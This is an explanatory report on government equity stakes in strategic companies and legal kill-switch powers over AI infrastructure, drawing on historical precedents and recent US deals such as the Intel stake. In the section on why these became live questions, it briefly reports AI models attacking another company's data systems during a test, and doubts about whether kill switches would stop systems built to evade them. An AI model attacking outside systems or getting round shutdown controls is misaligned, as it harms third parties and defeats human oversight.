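# Government shareholdings and emergency shutdown powers over AI infrastructure: precedents and arguments

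## What are government stakes and AI kill switches?

A government stake is a state's shareholding in a company, held directly or through a fund it owns. An AI kill switch is any means of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system quickly. People use the phrase both for the technical means, such as a control that cuts a model off from its users, and for an official's legal power to order somebody to use that control.

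Governments have long owned shares in airlines, banks and arms makers and held emergency powers over railways and telephone networks, but they have only recently begun to use these tools on AI infrastructure. AI infrastructure consists of the chips, data centres, power supply, networks, cloud services and hosted models on which AI systems run. The effect of a government shareholding or shutdown order depends heavily on which of these it applies to.

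### The layers of AI infrastructure

Nvidia and AMD design accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The accelerators go into data centres, which need a lot of electricity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services, which rent out computing time in such data centres. Customers connect over networks that telecommunications companies mostly operate.

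Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rent or own this computing power and use it to train models. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model (inference). The developer decides who gets the weights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three options: the developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests (hosted access), give them to approved users, or publish them for anyone to download. With hosted access, an operator can turn the model off. After publication, thousands of operators may be running the model, and the developer cannot turn off their copies.

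A single company can operate in several layers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart the links between about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network rather than a chain. OpenAI, for instance, is a research lab, supplies models to other businesses and operates a chatbot. A cloud company may rent computers to a developer while training a rival model.

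Market concentration varies widely between layers of AI infrastructure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index squares each firm's share of a market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000. Ten equal firms give 1,000 and a monopoly gives 10,000. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working accelerator, contributes 8,100 by itself (0.9² × 10,000).

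| Layer or step | Who leads | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | Taiwan (all firms there) | 92% | no figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three suppliers | about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | about 86% | no figure |
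| Cloud infrastructure | top three companies together | 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | largest provider | 19% | about 1,150 |

The bottom row uses data from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests to many models, and its heavy users may not be typical. The cloud row measures revenue, which is only a rough proxy for computing capacity. The figures are still good enough to show that several competing firms make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, while some of the hardware those models depend on comes from a single firm.

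Electricity has no comparable index because the problem there is delay. Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and are projected to use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. Utilities, grid operators and the officials who approve new lines therefore help determine where AI can grow.

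The narrowest points in the AI chip supply chain lie in Taiwan and the Netherlands, outside the reach of US competition law. Akimitsu argues that governments can contest them only with export controls and industrial policy. Buying a stake in a domestic chipmaker is one form of industrial policy, but it works slowly. Denying a company new chipmaking machines may restrict the supply of accelerators in later years, but it does not affect a model already running in a data centre. Anyone who wants to stop a system today has to go through the people who run the servers, the network or the model.

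### Profits, control and legal power

A government can have three separate kinds of rights or powers over a company. It can have a claim on profits, through dividends and rising share prices. It can have control rights, meaning a vote, a veto or a seat on the board. And it can have legal power, which comes from statute and binds the company whoever owns it.

A government can have a financial stake in a company, control over its decisions, or the legal power to shut down its services without having the other two. When the US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, so the stake gave the government a financial claim but almost no control. At U.S. Steel, the government holds a special share and can veto important decisions, but *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized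 Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) notes that the share brings no dividends. A government can also use legal power over a company without owning any shares. In June 2026, an export control directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers, as the company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

In practice, governments trade one form of leverage for another. The U.S. government gained its veto at U.S. Steel through its legal power over the company's sale. President Joe Biden had prohibited the sale to Japan's Nippon Steel on national security grounds, and President Donald Trump lifted the prohibition on condition that the companies accept an agreement that included the special share. The government received its Intel shares in return for money, much of it from grants it had already promised.

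A shareholder that also regulates the company is unlike other shareholders. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that US companies file after major events, Intel warned investors that the government's holding, together with its power over the laws that affect Intel, might substantially limit the deals the company could pursue. So a government stake with weak formal rights may still influence the board. How much influence it has depends on how the parties behave, which can't be determined from the contract. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, regards the recent US stakes as bids for control, whatever the parties call them.

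### Types of share

Ordinary shares, which Americans call common stock, normally carry one vote each and a proportional claim on whatever value remains after the company has paid its lenders and any preferred shareholders. Preferred shareholders usually collect a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and often give up the vote in exchange.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the price is $20 and the shares trade at $30, the holder gains $10 on each one, at the expense of existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink. Conditions can turn a warrant into a deterrent. The US government's warrants in Intel cover up to about 240 million shares at $20, but the government can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, the factories that make chips, falls below 51%. With shares at $30, selling the factories would let the government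 gain about $2.4 billion. The warrants give the government no vote on such a sale, but they make it expensive for existing shareholders.

A passive stake gives a government a share of a company's value but no board seat and little or no independent vote. These limits come from a contract, and the shares themselves may be ordinary. The Commerce Department, for example, has promised to vote its Intel shares as the board recommends, with some exceptions. One fairly broad exception lets it vote as it likes on any proposal that would materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government.

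A golden share lets a government veto specified decisions, regardless of how much of the company it owns. Friedman and colleagues observe that governments have typically created golden shares while privatising state companies, and cite Britain's in the arms maker BAE Systems and France's in the defence group Thales. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel lets it block, among other things, a move of the headquarters, a transfer of production or jobs abroad, and certain plant closures. It also lets the government appoint one director. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) used that right to put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board and gave the share's formal name, Class G Preferred Stock. Because a preferred share can give its holder extensive control without paying a dividend, the terms in a company's charter matter more than the share's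 label.

### Forms of shutdown power

The technical idea of a kill switch comes from industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) apply the idea to AI by asking at which level somebody intervenes and who has technical control there. This "intervention owner" need not be the developer. For example, a network operator might block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator might disconnect a single chip or the whole building. Broader action does more damage to bystanders, so an official trying to stop an incident needs to know where it is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to contact.

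The law can take hold of these controls in four ways.

The mildest kind of kill switch rule requires a company to be able to stop its AI system but lets the company decide when to do so. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the means to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. This duty makes sense even to people who distrust government orders, because a company can need to stop its system in an emergency for its own reasons.

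A power to order the brake's use moves the decision to an official, who under the same bill would be the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, the available measures would range from slowing a system down to shutting it down completely. However clear the law, a company cannot obey such an order quickly if it has never built a way to stop its model.

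Under licensing, by contrast, the company may not act without permission, and the government stops it by refusing or withdrawing that permission. Export controls are a form of licensing, since they require a government licence before goods, software or technology pass to foreigners. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic barred only foreign nationals from access, but the company disabled the models for everyone in order to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called it the first known US use of export control authorities of this kind. A licensing rule can evidently work as a shutdown power even if nobody designed it as one.

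Seizure goes furthest, because the state takes over the business, temporarily or permanently, and its appointees can then switch off anything the former managers could. Permanent nationalisation also gives the state the profits, while a temporary seizure may give it control but leave the old owners with their title. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Seizure still has limits as a kill switch. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company does not own the data centres where its models run, and seizing the developer does not recall weights it has already published.

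### Why both became live questions

The United States had generally avoided outright stakes in private firms for decades, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The Intel deal of August 2025 was a clear break, and by October 2026 the government had stakes in 40 companies, according to *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026). Klaassen lists chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy among their fields. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tentatively suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US public funds. Shutdown powers became an urgent issue in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the data systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during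 an internal test. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to draft AI safety rules that revived a kill switch idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Companies were already building emergency brakes by then, but Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that researchers did not know whether the brakes would work against a system built to get round them.

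### The questions at issue

The case for government stakes depends on whether owning shares changes what a company does or mostly brings in money, and on whether a state that profits from AI developers regulates them more gently. Shutdown powers raise the technical question of whether an order can shut down a system once copies of its weights exist outside the developer's servers. They also raise constitutional questions about who may give the order, on what evidence, and how soon a court can undo it. Governments have long held comparable powers over factories and communications. Did they use those powers only in emergencies, and what happened to the people affected when they did not?

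## What happened when governments took shares in strategic companies before AI?

### Secure supply: Anglo-Persian Oil

In May 1914 the British government agreed to buy a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. The Royal Navy was converting its ships from coal to oil, and Britain had almost no oil of its own. According to The Spectator (1914), the government would take £2,000,000 in ordinary shares, £1,000 in preference shares and £199,000 in debentures, a kind of company loan. Two government directors would join the board with power to veto any decision. The Admiralty also signed a supply contract at a secret price. The House of Commons approved the scheme by 254 votes to 18 (New Zealand Herald, 1914).

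A veto over everything would have alarmed the other shareholders, so the Treasury wrote to the company on the day of the agreement to say that the government directors would step in only on general policy. It gave four examples: activities that touched foreign, naval or military policy; a sale of the company or a change in its status; control of new drilling; and oil sales to foreigners, or unusual long contracts, that might endanger the navy's supplies. The other directors could appeal against a veto to the Treasury and the Admiralty. But the Treasury refused to make any of this binding, and the prime minister released the letter only 15 years later, in Hansard (1929), the official record of Parliament.

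Governments kept the promise even when it was inconvenient. In June 1914 a minister told the Commons that it would be wrong to make the company buy British machinery because this would hamper its commercial freedom (Hansard, 1914). In 1929 the prime minister declined to use the stake to force petrol prices down. In 1955 the Chancellor, R. A. Butler, was asked what the government had used its shareholder powers for over the previous 40 years. He replied that it did not interfere in commercial management and that the holding had been "extremely profitable" (Hansard, 1955). The government appears never to have used the veto.

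The shares did less to secure Britain's oil supply. In 1951 Iran nationalised the company's oilfields. The Treasury had written that April to ask for consultation "in good time" about events in Persia. Hansard (1952) records MPs demanding to know what the two government directors, on a board of 12, had reported about the approaching trouble. The minister would not say. Britain owned about 56% of the ordinary stock, but this gave it no control over oil in another country. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when the government still owned nearly half of BP, Prime Minister Edward Heath asked the company to favour British customers. BP's chairman, Eric Drake, had obligations to other countries and refused to act without a written instruction, which Heath did not give.

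The British government's stake in BP was a very good investment, partly because of a second purchase. When the oil company Burmah nearly went bankrupt at the end of 1974, the Bank of England bought Burmah's 21.5% of BP for £179 million. The Spectator (1987) put the return on that deal at 2,300% in 13 years. Ministers sold BP shares in stages from 1977, for £8,334 million before costs, according to a table in Hansard (1994).

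The government's last sale of BP shares, 31.5% of the company, coincided with the stock market crash of October 1987. Hansard (1987) records applications at the fixed price for barely 71 million of the 2,194 million shares on offer. The Kuwaiti state's investment office then started buying at the depressed price and held 18% of BP by 30 December, according to Moore (1988), a Treasury official. Moore also noted that the sale had ended all the government's rights and that ministers had kept no special share. The Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, conceded in the same file that the old rights could have stopped an unwelcome takeover, and that BP had asked the government to remove them. The government fell back on competition law, which it could use without owning shares in BP. After an inquiry by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, it ordered Kuwait in 1988 to cut its holding to 9.9%.

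### Building an industry: TSMC and Airbus

Taiwan's government took a stake in the chipmaker TSMC at its founding. Morris Chang, who headed the state's industrial research institute, proposed the company in 1985. In the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007), Chang recalled that it started with $220 million, of which 48% came from the government, 27% from the Dutch electronics group Philips and the rest from about a dozen Taiwanese investors. Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang built TSMC into a chipmaking colossus* (2026) gives nearly the same shares but only $145 million of capital at registration in 1987. Chang called the first four years "touch and go", and on either figure the state carried the largest part of a risk that private investors mostly refused.

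The customers who saved the company were firms with designs and no factories, Nvidia eventually among them.

The National Development Fund, the state fund that made the investment, has never sold its whole stake. FinanceAsia reported that the fund and Philips sold 3.1% in one deal for $1.304 billion, but the fund has held about 1.65 billion shares since at least 2012. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists the holding as 6.37% of TSMC, with a book cost of NT$497 million. The shares were worth about NT$3.7 trillion, some 7,500 times their book cost, at the closing price of NT$2,255 given in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$31.38 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026). A single quarterly dividend of NT$11.58 billion is about 23 times the book cost.

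This return is not typical of industrial policy. At the end of 2024 the same fund held 70 direct investments, from biotechnology to shipbuilding, but TSMC alone made up roughly 85% of its total assets at that day's share price. The fund's reputation as a model depends on the success of that one investment.

The fund had two representatives on the board TSMC elected in 1997 and now has one. It remains the largest shareholder, but Taiwan mainly uses investment approvals and technology export rules to control TSMC's most sensitive decision, which is what manufacturing processes it may take abroad. Both would still bind the company if the state sold all its shares.

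Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between a French state company, Aérospatiale, and a group of German firms. Spain's state-owned CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace, then also state-owned, in 1979. No European manufacturer was large enough to take on Boeing alone. Governments mostly supported Airbus with launch aid, a loan for one aircraft programme that the company repaid from sales of that aircraft. If the aircraft sold badly, taxpayers absorbed part of the loss, which makes it hard to calculate a single return on the public money. The World Trade Organization found that some of the support was illegal subsidy, and in 2019 authorised the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year.

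The governments that owned shares in Airbus used their influence, and not always for the company's commercial good. In 2012 its parent, EADS, wanted to merge with Britain's BAE Systems, but the German government's opposition stopped the merger. The shareholders then agreed to cap the combined holding of France, Germany and Spain at 28% and to end the states' right to name directors, while separate agreements protected sensitive military work. France and Germany each still own about 11% and Spain about 4%. Airbus is one of the few cases in which governments kept their shares but gave up much of their control.

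### Rescue: General Motors and AIG

The US government became the majority owner of General Motors in 2009 because the carmaker was bankrupt and no private lender would finance it. The Treasury put in $49.5 billion, most of which became a 60.8% stake. From the start, it committed to stay out of day-to-day management, put no government employees on the board, vote only on major matters such as mergers and the choice of directors, and sell its shares as soon as was practical.

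The rescue was slightly less hands-off than those limits suggest. In March 2009, before it owned any of the company, the Obama administration pushed out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, as a condition of further help. It also had a large say in choosing the new company's first board, and the bailout law allowed it to restrict executive pay. The government had this leverage because GM needed its money, and little of it remained once the company could raise money elsewhere.

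The Treasury sold its last GM shares on 9 December 2013. It had recovered $39 billion and lost $10.5 billion, according to The Columbian's *Government sells remaining stake in GM, loses $10.5B on bailout* (2013). Lincoln Daily News reported that the bailout programme's inspector general later pointed to another $826 million in the old, bankrupt GM that the Treasury did not expect to recover, which brings the loss to about $11 billion. The Treasury might have lost less by waiting. GM's shares had risen nearly 42% that year, and an analyst told the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sells rest of GM stock* (2013) that the exit felt "a little rushed". The government defended the bailout as a way to protect jobs, and the U.S. Treasury counted more than 340,000 new jobs in the car industry after the bankruptcies. The number of jobs that would have disappeared without the rescue is an estimate, and the people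 who decided on the rescue had an interest in a high figure.

Owning shares in GM gave the government no warning of a deadly defect in the company's cars. This part of the GM story is less familiar but matters more for AI. Two months after the government sold its last shares, GM began recalling 2.6 million cars with faulty ignition switches, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some GM engineers had known of trouble with the switch for years. The federal road safety agency had twice looked at the crash data and declined to open a formal investigation, in 2007 and in 2010, when the government was the majority owner. The Treasury had promised to stay out of the kind of company business in which the fault lay.

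In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, on the condition that the government receive 79.9% of the company. Three independent trustees held the shares and voted them on the Treasury's behalf, to keep the central bank from running an insurer. Total commitments later rose to about $182 billion. By the time the Treasury sold the last shares in December 2012, it and the Federal Reserve had recovered $22.7 billion more than they had paid out.

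Maurice Greenberg, AIG's former chief executive, sued through Starr International, which had been AIG's largest shareholder. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled in *Starr International v. United States* that the Federal Reserve could lend money but had no power to take a borrower's equity in return. The deal was therefore an illegal exaction, meaning that the government had taken something no law allowed it to demand. The judge awarded Starr no damages, reasoning that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and so the shareholders had lost nothing they would otherwise have kept.

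The Federal Circuit threw out the ruling on illegality in 2017. It held that any harm was to AIG as a company, so only AIG could sue over it, and AIG's board had already decided not to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018. The appeal therefore left open whether an agency may demand shares when Congress has given it only the power to lend. The case also showed that this question is hard to bring to court, since a company that has just accepted a government's help, and may need more, has little reason to sue.

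### A veto without ownership: golden shares

British ministers kept golden shares, nominally worth £1 each, in many of the companies they privatised in the 1980s, mainly to block foreign or hostile takeovers. They often allowed such takeovers anyway.

British ministers found golden shares, which let them deny a buyer control of a company, more useful for bargaining than for blocking takeovers. In January 1988, BP was preparing a bid for Britoil, a North Sea oil producer. According to Treasury papers, officials asked Britoil's chairman, Philip Shelbourne, whether the board could carry on if BP bought most of the shares and the government used its golden share to deny BP control. Shelbourne thought it could, unless BP bought all the other shares. An independent Britoil would then be unrealistic, he said, and a court might find it unreasonable to use the golden share against the only other shareholder.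 The government's lawyers disagreed. Shelbourne also wanted the share gone, and a colleague argued that it had deterred other bidders and might have held the price down. That February, the government let BP take over Britoil in return for assurances about jobs and investment in Scotland, which BP would probably not have given if the government had had no veto. In 1989, the government gave up its golden share in Jaguar early so that Ford could buy the carmaker. Britain still holds golden shares in BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce.

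The European Commission objected to such shares because they discourage investors from other member states, and it took one government after another to the EU's Court of Justice. The court first asked whether the special right made cross-border investment less attractive. If so, the right restricted the free movement of capital, and the government had to show a reason of public interest, such as public security. Wanting to protect a national champion was not enough. The right could go no further than that reason required. The government also had to set precise criteria so that investors could know when it might use the right, and investors had to be able to challenge its use in court.

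Two judgments from the same day in June 2002 show which special powers over companies the court would allow governments to keep. France had given itself the right to approve in advance any shareholding above set levels in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, and to oppose the sale of certain subsidiaries. The court accepted that securing the oil supply in a crisis was a legitimate aim, but ruled against France because the decree named no criteria for refusal. In two energy companies, Belgium could oppose some management decisions and the sale of strategic gas pipelines. The court upheld these powers because Belgium had to act after the fact, within a short deadline and for stated reasons of energy supply, and a court could review its decision. Britain lost over the airport operator BAA in 2003, after arguing that its special share was a matter of ordinary company law and so outside the treaty.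 The Netherlands lost over its telephone and postal companies in 2006.

### China's 1% shares

Chinese officials developed a version of the golden share that gives the state influence over a company's products. The Communist Party proposed "special management shares" for state media companies in 2013 and later extended the idea to private internet firms. In 2020 a state investor paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of a unit of Weibo, the social media platform. In 2021 another state investor took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese apps, and in 2023 a third bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. The investors have ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

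These state investors can each name a director, although a 1% shareholder normally has no say in how a company is run. The director is one of three at the ByteDance unit, and the state investor in Weibo's unit can also veto certain content decisions. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the ByteDance director can vote on senior appointments and has a right to control content on the company's Chinese platforms. ByteDance says the stake has no bearing on TikTok, its app for users outside China, which other subsidiaries operate.

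There is no public count of how often the directors have used these rights. The sums are too small for the financial return to matter, and there is no sign that the government plans to sell its shares. China's regulators had the legal power to order companies to delete posts long before they owned any shares. The board seat also lets them learn of plans before launch and vote on who carries them out, without issuing a public order that anyone could contest.

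### What carries over to AI companies

The great returns on state shareholdings came from buying when few others would, as Taiwan did in the 1980s and the Bank of England did during a crash. A struggling chipmaker may offer that chance, but a leading AI developer does not. In November 2026, TSMC itself approved up to $500 million for shares in Anthropic at Anthropic's flotation price, and up to $500 million for preferred shares in OpenAI (黃, 2026, *台積電重大宣布！Q3每股配息9元 再砸最多10億美元入股OpenAI、Anthropic*). Such a price already reflects high expectations of success. A government that wants to pay less has to offer something else in exchange or pressure the company, and the *Starr* litigation leaves it unclear how far an agency may go.

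The problem of location applies to AI almost unchanged. Britain's majority shareholding in Anglo-Persian did not keep oil flowing out of Iran, and no American or European shareholding would put a factory in Taiwan or a data centre in the Gulf beyond the reach of its host government. For supply in ordinary times, the Admiralty's contract is a better model than share ownership. A state that needs computing power in an emergency can buy a right to it in advance without owning any of the company.

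These vetoes would work poorly for AI companies. They catch slow, visible decisions that must come before a board, such as a merger, the sale of a pipeline or the move of a headquarters. Nobody can move an oilfield or an aircraft factory overnight, but somebody can copy a model's weights in hours, and a company can publish them without selling any assets. A golden share could cover this if its terms required consent to release weights or launch a new model. The nearest precedent for such a right over products is in China, where the government used it to control what people read.

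Under European case law, an EU government that wanted a veto over a domestic AI company would be safest with one like Belgium's, which was limited to a short list of decisions and came with a deadline, stated security reasons and a right of appeal to a court. Belgium's ministers had weeks to object to the sale of a gas pipeline, but the same procedure would probably be too slow for an AI model that is already spreading.

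## Which stakes do governments now hold in AI infrastructure?

The US government's stake in Intel began as a grant. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, the Commerce Department agreed in November 2024 to pay Intel up to about $7.9 billion as the company reached construction milestones. Intel also won money from the Secure Enclave programme, which pays for a protected supply of chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In December 2024 Intel's finance chief called the grant agreement "ironclad", according to an Intel shareholder's lawsuit (Paisner 2026, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*). In August 2025 the Trump administration asked for shares in return for the money it had yet to pay.

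### The Intel agreement

The government's contract with Intel covers 433.3 million new shares, 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. The government received 274.6 million shares for releasing $5.695 billion of factory grants early, which works out at $20.74 a share. The other 158.7 million, priced at $20 each, went into escrow with a third party, which hands them over as the government pays out $3.175 billion of Secure Enclave money.

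The escrow terms give the government a financial incentive not to pay Intel when the share price is below $40. If the programme ends with some of the money unpaid, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the shares still in escrow for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. At a share price of P dollars, the government gains P − 20 on each of these shares by paying and P/2 by not paying, so paying is better only above $40. Intel traded at about $25 when the two sides signed, so the government stood to gain $5 a share by paying Intel, its supplier of military chips, and $12.50 by not paying. The price has since risen well above $40, which removes the incentive for as long as it stays there.

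In exchange for the shares, the government stopped holding Intel to a building schedule. According to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Commerce Department removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached. It also agreed to treat all six projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce immediately declared the projects complete and stopped requiring progress reports on the old milestones. Intel can now decide largely on commercial grounds whether to finish its much-delayed Ohio plant.

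By contrast, the warrants tied to 51% ownership of the foundry business discourage Intel from selling its factories, and they have become a much stronger deterrent as the shares have risen. At $63.06 a share, they would bring the government about $10.4 billion before allowing for dilution (240.5 million shares × a gain of $43.06 each). The warrants expire in August 2030 and do nothing to make Intel invest in the factories, so it could keep its 51% and let the business shrink.

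Commerce has no seat on Intel's board and has promised to vote with the board. Paisner objects that this promise gives the directors a reliable block of almost 10% in any dispute with other shareholders. Intel could have avoided this by issuing non-voting stock. The government was free to start selling in late August 2026, but only through offerings that banks spread among many investors, so it can't sell the whole block to one buyer.

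*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents that Wired obtained about the US government's offer to Intel. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the talks for a negotiation. He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. According to its minutes, the board found the economic terms unattractive in their existing form. The directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

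Other companies have refused. Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, turned down the administration's demand for control, according to *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* (DeHaven, 2026). DeHaven adds that refusing is harder for a company waiting for a federal permit or promised money. Intel was waiting for billions, and two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly called for its chief executive to resign.

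### What the Intel stake is worth

Intel closed at $63.06 on 3 December 2026, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). At that price, all 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow, are worth $27.3 billion. The government's price for them was $8.87 billion, which gives it a paper gain of about $18.5 billion. By midday on 4 December the shares had dropped to $59.70, which cut the stake's value by about $1.5 billion.

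The government's gain on its Intel stake depends heavily on the date. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the stake at about $61 billion at Intel's record close on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November.

The gain also depends on what the government would otherwise have done with the $8.87 billion. If it would have kept the money, the gain is $18.5 billion. If it would have paid the grants anyway, it got the shares for no extra cash, so Trump's claim to have paid nothing is true in that sense. But the second comparison leaves out the milestones that the grants were supposed to buy.

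The government bought its Intel shares at a good time, but it is much less clear that its ownership made Intel more valuable. Nvidia bought Intel shares at $23.28 in a deal that closed in December 2025, and by November 2026 its $5 billion stake was worth about $12 billion. Other chip companies, including Arm and Marvell, also hit records in June and then fell by more than half. Federal backing may have reassured Intel's customers and investors, but nobody can separate that effect from the boom in chip stocks. Nor is a rising share price evidence that the United States has a safer supply of chips.

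### Price floors, vetoes and a cut of sales

The Defense Department's July 2025 deal with MP Materials did more to change a company's business. MP runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, the main American source of rare earths, which go into magnets for missiles, motors and data centre hard drives. The department bought $400 million of convertible preferred shares and received a warrant to buy more shares. Converting the preferred shares and exercising the warrant would give it about 15% of MP.

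The department also guaranteed MP a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet ingredient, for ten years. If the market price is $60, the department pays the missing $50. If the price rises above $110, it eventually takes 30% of the excess. It also promised to find buyers for the entire output of a new magnet factory. China dominates this market, and low Chinese prices can ruin a new mine elsewhere. Shares alone would not remove that risk. The shares let taxpayers recover some of the value their guarantee creates, but taxpayers could still pay a lot if prices stay low.

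At U.S. Steel the government put up no money for its golden share. Without the consent of the president or a designee, the company may not:

- reduce, waive or delay $14 billion of investment that Nippon Steel promised
- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home outside the United States
- change its name
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- close or idle existing plants before agreed dates, except for ordinary temporary stoppages
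- buy certain competing American businesses, or take certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing

In September 2025, months after the government received its golden share, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City works in Illinois while continuing to pay the workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to veto the plan, and the company reversed its decision. A 10% stake in U.S. Steel on the terms of the Intel deal would not have given the government this power.

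Nvidia's arrangement with the US government involves no ownership. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put the deal into effect. In December Trump announced that the government would take 25% of sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. Because the tariff taxes an import, it avoids the constitutional ban.

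The revenue share carries no investment risk for taxpayers and gives them no say over Nvidia, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve exports that its security officials might want to stop. The government's Intel shares create a weaker version of that conflict, because a sale to China helps the share price only indirectly.

### The stakes of 2026

By 2026 Commerce had made equity a normal part of its chip programme. Under its call for research proposals, companies may have to give the government shares, warrants, royalties or licences to their inventions. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave Commerce $277 million of equity for a grant of the same amount, so the grant was in effect a share purchase. It also gave warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements, another magnet maker, and affiliates of the metal refiner Crucible Metals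 also gave equity for their awards.

Perhaps the most interesting of the new chip stakes is in xLight, which received $150 million to develop a different light source for the kind of chip-printing machine that only ASML makes. SandboxAQ received $500 million to find new chipmaking materials with AI, and I-Pulse received $250 million for chips that survive harsh conditions. Commerce has also announced nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion, and seven for the computing supply chain, worth $874 million. It says all of them will include equity.

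The money for the research stakes came from an $11 billion research budget, from which Commerce had earlier cancelled $7.8 billion in awards. GAO found no public explanation of how, if at all, the new investments would meet the research duties that Congress had set. GAO also withheld details of several equity agreements as proprietary, so taxpayers cannot find out how much of those companies they own.

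Other departments have taken stakes in minerals and power. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) lists stakes of 10% in Trilogy Metals and 40% in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. The Energy Department deferred $182 million of Lithium Americas' debt payments in exchange for warrants for 5% of the company, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals*.

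The main deal in the electricity sector is the government's October 2025 agreement with the reactor maker Westinghouse. The government promised to arrange at least $80 billion of new reactors, and in return it can receive 20% of Westinghouse's cash distributions once these exceed $17.5 billion. It can also require Westinghouse to list on the stock market by 2029 if the company is worth at least $30 billion. New reactors take many years to build, so they will do little for data centres that need electricity now.

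DeHaven's count of 40 companies is based on the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*, which includes pending deals and warrants that the government has not exercised. The dashboard leaves out investments by the International Development Finance Corporation, an agency that Congress expressly allowed to buy minority stakes.

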